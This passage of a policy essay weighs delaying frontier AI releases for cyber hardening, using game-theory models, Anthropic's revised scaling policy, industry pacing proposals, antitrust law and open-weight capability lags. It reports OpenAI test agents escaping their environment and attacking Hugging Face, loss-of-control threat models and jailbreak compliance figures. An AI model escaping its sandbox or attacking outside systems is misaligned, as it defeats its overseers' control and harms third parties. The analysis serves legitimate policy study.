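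Critics of holding back models can cite the GPT-2 hold as a false alarm that rivals could have undercut at any time. The computer scientist David Bau thought it "felt like theater", but *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) praised the Mythos hold because Anthropic had seen the dangerous ability in its own tests and had real revenue at stake. Supporters of holds value the GPT-2 case as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them.

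GPT-2's staged release provides little evidence about whether delaying a model for cyber hardening works. The absence of misuse could mean that staging helped or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, and readers of its text had no equivalent of a software patch to install. The more useful lesson is that releasing successively larger versions gave OpenAI evidence about each one before it published the next.

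### Benefits lost while waiting

A frontier model that finds security flaws also writes business software, analyses scientific data and helps doctors with paperwork. Keeping it from general release delays all these uses. The signatories of the letter Microsoft organised wanted AI to spread through factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and argued that competition from open weights would lower costs.

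In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 American law requiring proof that new drugs work had done patients more harm than good by keeping useful drugs off the market. Regulators tend to hear from people harmed by a bad drug and seldom from people a missing drug would have helped. A similar bias could affect decisions to delay AI models, because the victims of an attack are easier to identify than a firm that would have grown faster with a better model.

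The loss from delaying a model depends on what people can use in the meantime. If a new model is worth $100 a month more to a business than its current one, a four-month delay costs that business $400, however much AI is worth to it in total. Some benefits arrive later, but a patient who needed help during those months may never get them.

The argument from lost benefits counts most against withholding a whole model. After Fable 5's general release, biologists and accountants lost little from the continuing limits on its hacking ability, except when the safeguards misread their requests. Lost benefits are therefore a good reason to build safeguards quickly and withhold less of a model, but a weaker reason to release every ability at once.

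### What a developer cannot take back

A developer can end a delay at any time, but it cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards.

Such a mistake would mostly harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as patients of a hospital that attackers shut down. Advocates of release can rightly answer that a hold also harms people who had no say, including defenders who can't get the model. But a developer can shorten a hold once it sees the damage.

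The objection is weaker when the developer hosts the model. After the American order in June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, and Fable 5 became generally available again on 1 July. A developer can evidently withdraw a model it hosts, but not the exploits that customers have already written with the model.

Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more ability "in the shadows". He would publish them anyway, because he fears a world in which Chinese models run commands on most Western servers and thinks nobody can stop the ability from spreading. In his view, the added danger is only the difference between the new model and the best one attackers can already download, and that difference shrinks every time a rival publishes a stronger model.

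## The case that no developer or country can afford to wait alone

A hold stops protecting most people once a rival releases a comparable model, and a developer that keeps waiting after that loses customers while adding almost no protection. Many people who make this argument object to waiting alone but would accept a hold that every developer joined. Governments apply the same reasoning to countries.

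### What a company gives up

The most obvious loss from delaying a model is revenue. Customers who want the strongest model buy it from whoever sells it, while the developer's biggest costs continue. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power through 2028 at about $78 billion as of May, and a late release does not reduce them.

A leading company can also hire and set an example more easily. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in front, so a careful company that fell behind would lose some of its influence over less careful ones. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

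A leader's influence is hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Dubach replies that shared pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance. He also thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic now that it competes with them for large contracts.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

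Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. The original version committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

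Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a worse result for all. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Its announcement also gave other reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned towards competitiveness, and no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

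The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when it would lose little by waiting, or when all its competitors at that level are being careful.

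Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the older promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They also note that version 3.0 removed the references to hacking, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. None of the new thresholds would have required the company to hold Mythos back over its hacking ability. Anthropic still announced a restricted release of Mythos, six weeks after saying it could not promise to wait alone. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

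Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them made it harder for laboratories to trust each other and for laboratories and governments to do so. Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz's objection is the more serious one for delaying models, because a company that might wait if its rivals did must be able to trust their promises to wait.

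### What a country gives up

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, applies the argument to states. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also says that a state can start using a new ability to find vulnerabilities within weeks.

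Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In its other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic expects that companies in both countries would then feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and that governments would avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

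By this argument, a lead gives a country room for caution, since a country a year ahead could hold a model back for four months and still be in front. American officials have more often treated the lead as a reason to avoid restrictions. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, welcomed the repeal of President Biden's order on AI, saying it had "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

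### A game with two laboratories

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the fear of falling behind as a formula. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If ψ is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one pauses at 10 while the other reaches 12, the first country's security falls to −2. The formula has no term for the damage a dangerous model does, so under this formula a pause can only hurt the country that pauses.

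Adding the damage changes the result. Suppose laboratories A and B have each finished an equally capable model and can release it now or hold it. If both hold, each gets 0. Releasing into an unprepared world, whether one laboratory does it or both, does damage *D* to each. A laboratory that releases alone also takes customers and staff worth 3 from the other, so it gets 3 − *D* and the other gets −3 − *D*. If both release, neither gains on the other and each gets −*D*.

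| What the laboratories do | *D* = 1 | *D* = 5 | *D* = 5, and an outsider releases later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 each | 0 each | −2.5 each |
| One releases alone | 2 for the releaser, −4 for the other | −2 for the releaser, −8 for the other | −2 for the releaser, −8 for the other |
| Both release | −1 each | −5 each | −5 each |

With *D* = 1, A does better by releasing whatever B does. If B holds, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by holding. If B releases, A gets −1 by releasing and −4 by holding. The same is true for B, so both release and get −1, although each would get 0 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to hold would not help, because A does better by releasing even if it is certain that B will keep its word.

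With *D* = 5, if B holds, A gets 0 by holding and −2 by releasing, so it does better to hold. It still does better to release if B does. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, because A will hold if it is confident enough that B will too. If A thinks B will hold with probability *p*, holding is better when *p* × *D* is more than 3. With *D* = 5, A has to think it more than 60% likely that B will hold.

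The last column adds an outsider, such as a developer of open-weight models, that will release a comparable model later whatever A and B do. A joint hold then avoids only a fraction *f* of the damage, for example because software makers patch some flaws before the outsider's release. If *f* is 0.5, each laboratory ends up with −2.5 if both hold, but a laboratory that releases alone ends up with −2. Releasing alone is better because the gain of 3 exceeds the damage that holding would avoid, *fD*, which is 2.5. The laboratories are back in a prisoner's dilemma even though the damage is as large as before. Assurance works only if *f* is above 0.6.

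These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. *D* counts only the damage that each laboratory suffers or cares about. When criminals use a company's model to shut down a hospital, the company bears a small part of the damage and its government bears more. The same release could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for two companies and an assurance game for their countries.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites Katzke and Futerman, and Young, who argue that the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma, because racing itself makes a great-power war or a loss of control more likely. That argument assumes a very large *D*. Hacking does serious damage, but people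 can usually repair it, and a hold may only postpone much of it. The more pessimistic model, the prisoner's dilemma, is therefore easier to defend for cyber holds than for superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "suicide region" in which competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss. Both laboratories are in that position when *D* = 5 and each expects the other to release.

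### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up as a race gets closer. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

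A team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by cutting precautions when *μ* is small.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose half of full safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. If the two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety.

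Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing rivals' progress usually increases the danger. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader needs to go only fast enough to discourage the second-place team, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.3 ahead with *e* = 1 takes 30% of full precautions. With two teams and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is about 42% when capabilities are public and zero when nobody knows them.

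Extra teams can reduce the danger, however, if skill matters a good deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Today's developers are close to the public case, since they can buy each other's models and AISI publishes how several of them perform on the same cyber ranges. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to worry about that openness, but developers in the assurance game need to know something different, which is whether a rival will hold. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

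Their model is purely theoretical and fits a cyber hold imperfectly. It assumes one race with one winner, but AI companies release new models every few months, and a company that comes second can lead the next time. It also treats safety as a property of the winner's AI, and leaves out the protection people get when a hold gives others time to patch software.

Later work suggests that a leader may be able to wait alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-seeking firms whose capabilities can run ahead of safety research. It describes a pattern in which the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The leader's pause resembles Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead. The danger then comes mostly from the firm behind, as the title of *Falling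 Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also indicates.

### Whether a release delay costs capability

The race argument is strongest if a developer that delays loses its place at the frontier, and weaker if it loses only sales. While a release is on hold, the developer's staff can still use the finished model to write code and run experiments for the next one, unless the company also limits internal use. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors.

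Delaying a release can even protect a lead in capability. Anthropic's *2028* paper accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks, in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies and train their own models on the answers they get. They cannot do this to an unreleased model. To keep the lead, the paper proposes tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. Only the exports depend much on releasing models quickly.

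Sales eventually affect capability, because revenue pays for chips. Anthropic thinks countries also compete over how widely their own economies use AI and whose AI the rest of the world buys, and release matters for both. It ranks these below having the most capable models, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by doing better in these areas. It also dislikes the word "race", because it sees no point at which one side will have won for good. A few lost months therefore matter less than in the contest Armstrong and colleagues describe.

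Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its November delay, Nolan reported. This is weak evidence that investors weren't alarmed by the delay, since the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which suggests that such losses are real but that a company can survive them.

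Shrinking the prize for releasing alone can change a laboratory's choice. If the prize is 1 instead of 3, with *D* = 5 and *f* = 0.5, a joint hold avoids more damage (2.5) than a laboratory would gain by defecting, so assurance that the others will hold is enough again. An agreement could also remove the fear of losing the prize without making it smaller. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

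### Safety rules beside a compute advantage

In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how far safety rules would set America back in its competition with China. He put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he thought was worth one to two years. The safety laws under discussion, which he examined next, mostly required companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results.

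Alexander guessed that such testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of his low estimate of the price of training a future model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost to perhaps 1% of that price, and he allowed another 1% for stricter rules later. An American company that could have trained a model 10 times bigger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times bigger. Selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, could cut the overall advantage to about two to one. Alexander noted that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported those sales.

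Alexander's argument is a good reply to people who oppose every safety rule by citing China, but it doesn't show that holds do little harm, because he was estimating the burden of tests and paperwork. A four-month hold would use up a sixth to a third of a one-to-two-year lead if it delayed everything American companies do, and more if the real lead is shorter. Alexander thinks China is most likely to win in applications, meaning the use of AI in factories, drones and other products. His analysis suggests a hold would hurt there, because businesses cannot build products on a model they cannot buy.

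### The charge that lobbyists made the race

Some critics reject the premise that the United States and China are racing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces how American technology companies promoted the idea when it suited them. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook faced regulation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan and cited China in support of every request.

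Transformer blames opponents of regulation, but also Amodei, who has long argued for export controls, and research centres that its own main funder has supported. It accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger.

A lobbyist's motive doesn't make a claim false, so the evidence about China matters more than the motive. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that American companies say they are racing to build. The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one effort, which a state project to build AGI would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies invest far less than American ones.

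If Transformer is right, American officials have less reason to fear that a short delay would give China a decisive advantage. But a Chinese developer outside a joint hold, even one that only wants cheap, useful models for factories, may still publish the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws, and attackers can use it whatever its maker intended. How much damage the hold prevents would then depend on when that model appeared and how much software people had patched by then.

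## The case for release dates agreed in common or set by law

Many people accept that a developer or country loses by waiting alone, and conclude that rules on release timing should bind everyone at the frontier. Laboratories could agree on dates or conditions among themselves, a legislature could impose them on every developer in its country, or governments could agree on them with each other.

Penalties reduce what a laboratory gains by releasing early. In the earlier game with an outsider that releases later, a laboratory gained 0.5 by breaking a joint hold. A fine of more than 0.5 for early release turns that gain into a loss, and a fine of more than 3 makes holding the better choice even for a laboratory that expects its rival to release. But fining these two laboratories does not change the outsider's release date, so the hold still prevents only part of the damage.

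### The letter and the three-step plan

Proposals for a shared limit predate the current models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, backed by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. None did. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

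Employees of the leading companies revived the idea on 28 July 2026 with a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. According to Fortune (2026), they include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want these tools to be available if the world needs them, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

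The statement is about AI systems that do AI research and does not mention software flaws or release dates. One signatory, however, points out in a comment that frontier models can now find and exploit real vulnerabilities. Another warns that "this works only if it is done internationally".

Amodei's essay of 12 September took up the letter's title and gave two reasons for acting at once. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI had lost control of agents it was testing. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Amodei proposed three steps:

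1. Each frontier company gives outside "embedded evaluators" the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

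Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

### Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's limits

By November Amodei wanted legislation because he thought one company breaking its voluntary commitments was enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, embedded evaluators, and two limits on speed.

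One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to help build its successor. Amodei compares this to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would have a narrow exemption. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days.

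The other would tie progress to safety. Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, but preferred a rule that blocks a model above a set capability threshold until its safeguards catch up, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He wants states to be free to set stricter rules than these federal ones, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

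A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They propose limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, because people might be unable to control even a well-behaved system if they could not understand it. The limit could rise over time.

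Amodei differs most clearly from Altman and Brockman on enforcement. He wants Congress to act and agencies to have the power to block models, while they name no enforcer or penalty. They do describe the problem that shared rules should solve, writing that OpenAI paused some training in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

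OpenAI would base its thresholds on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is therefore a poor trigger for delaying a release for cyber hardening. A model's success on AISI's simulated networks measures its hacking ability more directly.

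### Those who want a ban or a pause

Some people think slowing down is not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, answered Amodei's November essay with "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence drew more than 50,000 signatures, the AI Safety Newsletter reports. Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei asks of Congress, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he calls even the best practice that Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate".

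Anthropic has come close to endorsing a joint pause. In June, an essay from its research institute said it would be good for the world to have that option, and that Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. As Felstead recounts, the essay proposed that laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts and ends the pause and who decides. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A brief, verified pause might still be compatible with that view, but the emphasis had changed.

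### Loss of control and cyber attacks

Most of these proposals concern loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Few would do much to help companies patch old software.

| Proposal | What it would delay | Main danger it addresses | Effect on patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Automated AI research, if governments later chose to slow it | Loss of control | Indirect |
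| 60–90 day wait | Use of a new model to build the next one | Loss of control | Indirect, because the next model may arrive later |
| Amodei's testing and threshold rules | Training or release of a model without adequate safeguards | Cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Possible extra time, but no link to patches |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | Progress beyond each threshold | Loss of control, with some attention to misuse | Indirect |
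| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligent AI, permanently | Loss of control | None for present models |

None of these proposals would make a release wait until people had patched their software. The 60–90 day wait would only stop a developer's own researchers from using a new model to build the next one, so the developer could sell the model to the public on the first day. The wait could help defenders by delaying better hacking tools, but only to the extent that building those tools depends on the newest model. Even if the wait applied to release, it would be shorter than the 135 days that Anthropic's disclosure process can take.

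A general slowdown could also deprive defenders of better tools. Brockman has argued that cyber defenders need the most capable systems because malicious hackers already have such technology, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*.

A shared hold for hardening would therefore need its own terms. The closest proposal is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead describes. When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met set safety thresholds. For a cyber hold, the test could use a simulated network, and developers could resume once a set share of machines had the patches installed.

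### Antitrust law

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on release dates. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that delays a model on its own runs little risk because it has agreed with nobody. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harms, but they condemn some outright whatever their purpose, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A court would have to decide which way to treat a joint delay, which would be an agreement between direct competitors about when to sell their products.

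If a court did weigh benefits and harms, safety might not count as a benefit. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by states.

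The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. Purely voluntary pauses are the safest but the least useful, while a formal agreement carries the greatest risk. In an intermediate version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. That is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The features that would make a joint pause work, such as binding commitments, notification, checks and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

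*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". Altman said in September that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before reassuring the public, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He is right about measures that each company can take alone, such as hiring auditors, but a common release date requires an agreement.

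Laboratories might be able to share some safety work without an antitrust waiver. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the American antitrust agencies they should ask whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. By that test, laboratories could more safely share the flaws their models find than agree on a release date. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter even joint testing and information sharing. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says the existing legal protection for joint research covers only part of the problem.

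A statute would mostly remove the antitrust risk, because if Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait, obeying would not be a conspiracy. This is a strong reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, although Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was imminent.

### Checking that others are waiting

Laboratories would also need to know that their rivals were keeping the agreement, and Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide that assurance. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the permissions of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Unlike outsiders, they could see when a company starts a training run and which model its researchers use. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

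Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can report a breach but can't punish it. Reporting might still be enough in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

A hold on general release is easier to check than a slowdown in research because sales to the public are visible. Evaluators would still have to find out whether a laboratory had finished a comparable model and whether it was quietly selling access under the name of defensive work.

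### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement binds only those who sign it. In June someone told Scientific American that, even leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed Amodei's essay three months later, but the endorsement required nothing of him. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation of every American frontier company, including the unwilling ones.

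American law would not stop foreign developers from publishing the weights of a comparable model during a hold. Even an American ban on publishing dangerous weights would not keep people from using foreign ones. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Agreement between states could close the gap, but neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

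### Who would write the rules

Critics also object to the people who would design the limits. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel because established companies can afford heavy regulation and newcomers can't. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. After a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, an Anthropic lobbyist promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

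Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock market listing despite his worries. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while the debate over AI is taking place in the open before a wary public.

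The cartel charge applies more strongly to a common release date than to safety tests. Tests cost frontier companies little compared with training, and a rule that covers only the most capable models would not affect most newcomers. But a common date would let established companies keep selling their current models without fear that a competitor would release a better one. Having an independent body set the date and publish its reasons would reduce the danger of a cartel.

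Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. An agency that misjudged a model could keep it from every hospital and software maker at once, or clear it for every attacker. Leaving the decision to companies has a similar weakness, because whichever developer releases first ends the hold for everyone.

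## Whether fixes spread before rivals catch up

The benefit of delaying a model depends on whether defenders can find flaws, write fixes and install them before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. Several groups have measured how long a lead over rivals lasts. The time defenders need is harder to measure, because a vast number of organisations must install the fixes and they seldom report what they have installed.

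### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The test was lenient, since an open-weight model passed if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

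Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. A model also needs enough public results to get a score, and a held model has few. Another reason to add time for a hold is that Epoch counts from the closed model's release, but defenders in a restricted release get the model earlier. Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview about two months before the public got a model of the same class.

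The index measures general ability, and a model can be strong at mathematics but weak at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the source of the four-to-seven-month lag that supporters of holds cite. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

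AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. It also warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Barry's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier on Epoch's hacking index.

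Whether fixes spread in time also depends on what counts as catching up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, and published the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model could get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome into working exploits. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious level, full control of the target, on 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 never did.

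On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated network attack, the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the American models 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. An attacker who can make ten attempts would consider Kimi K3 caught up, though one who needs a dependable tool for writing exploits would consider it well behind. Someone planning a hold should use the shorter lag of three and a half months, because attackers can repeat a cheap attempt until it works.

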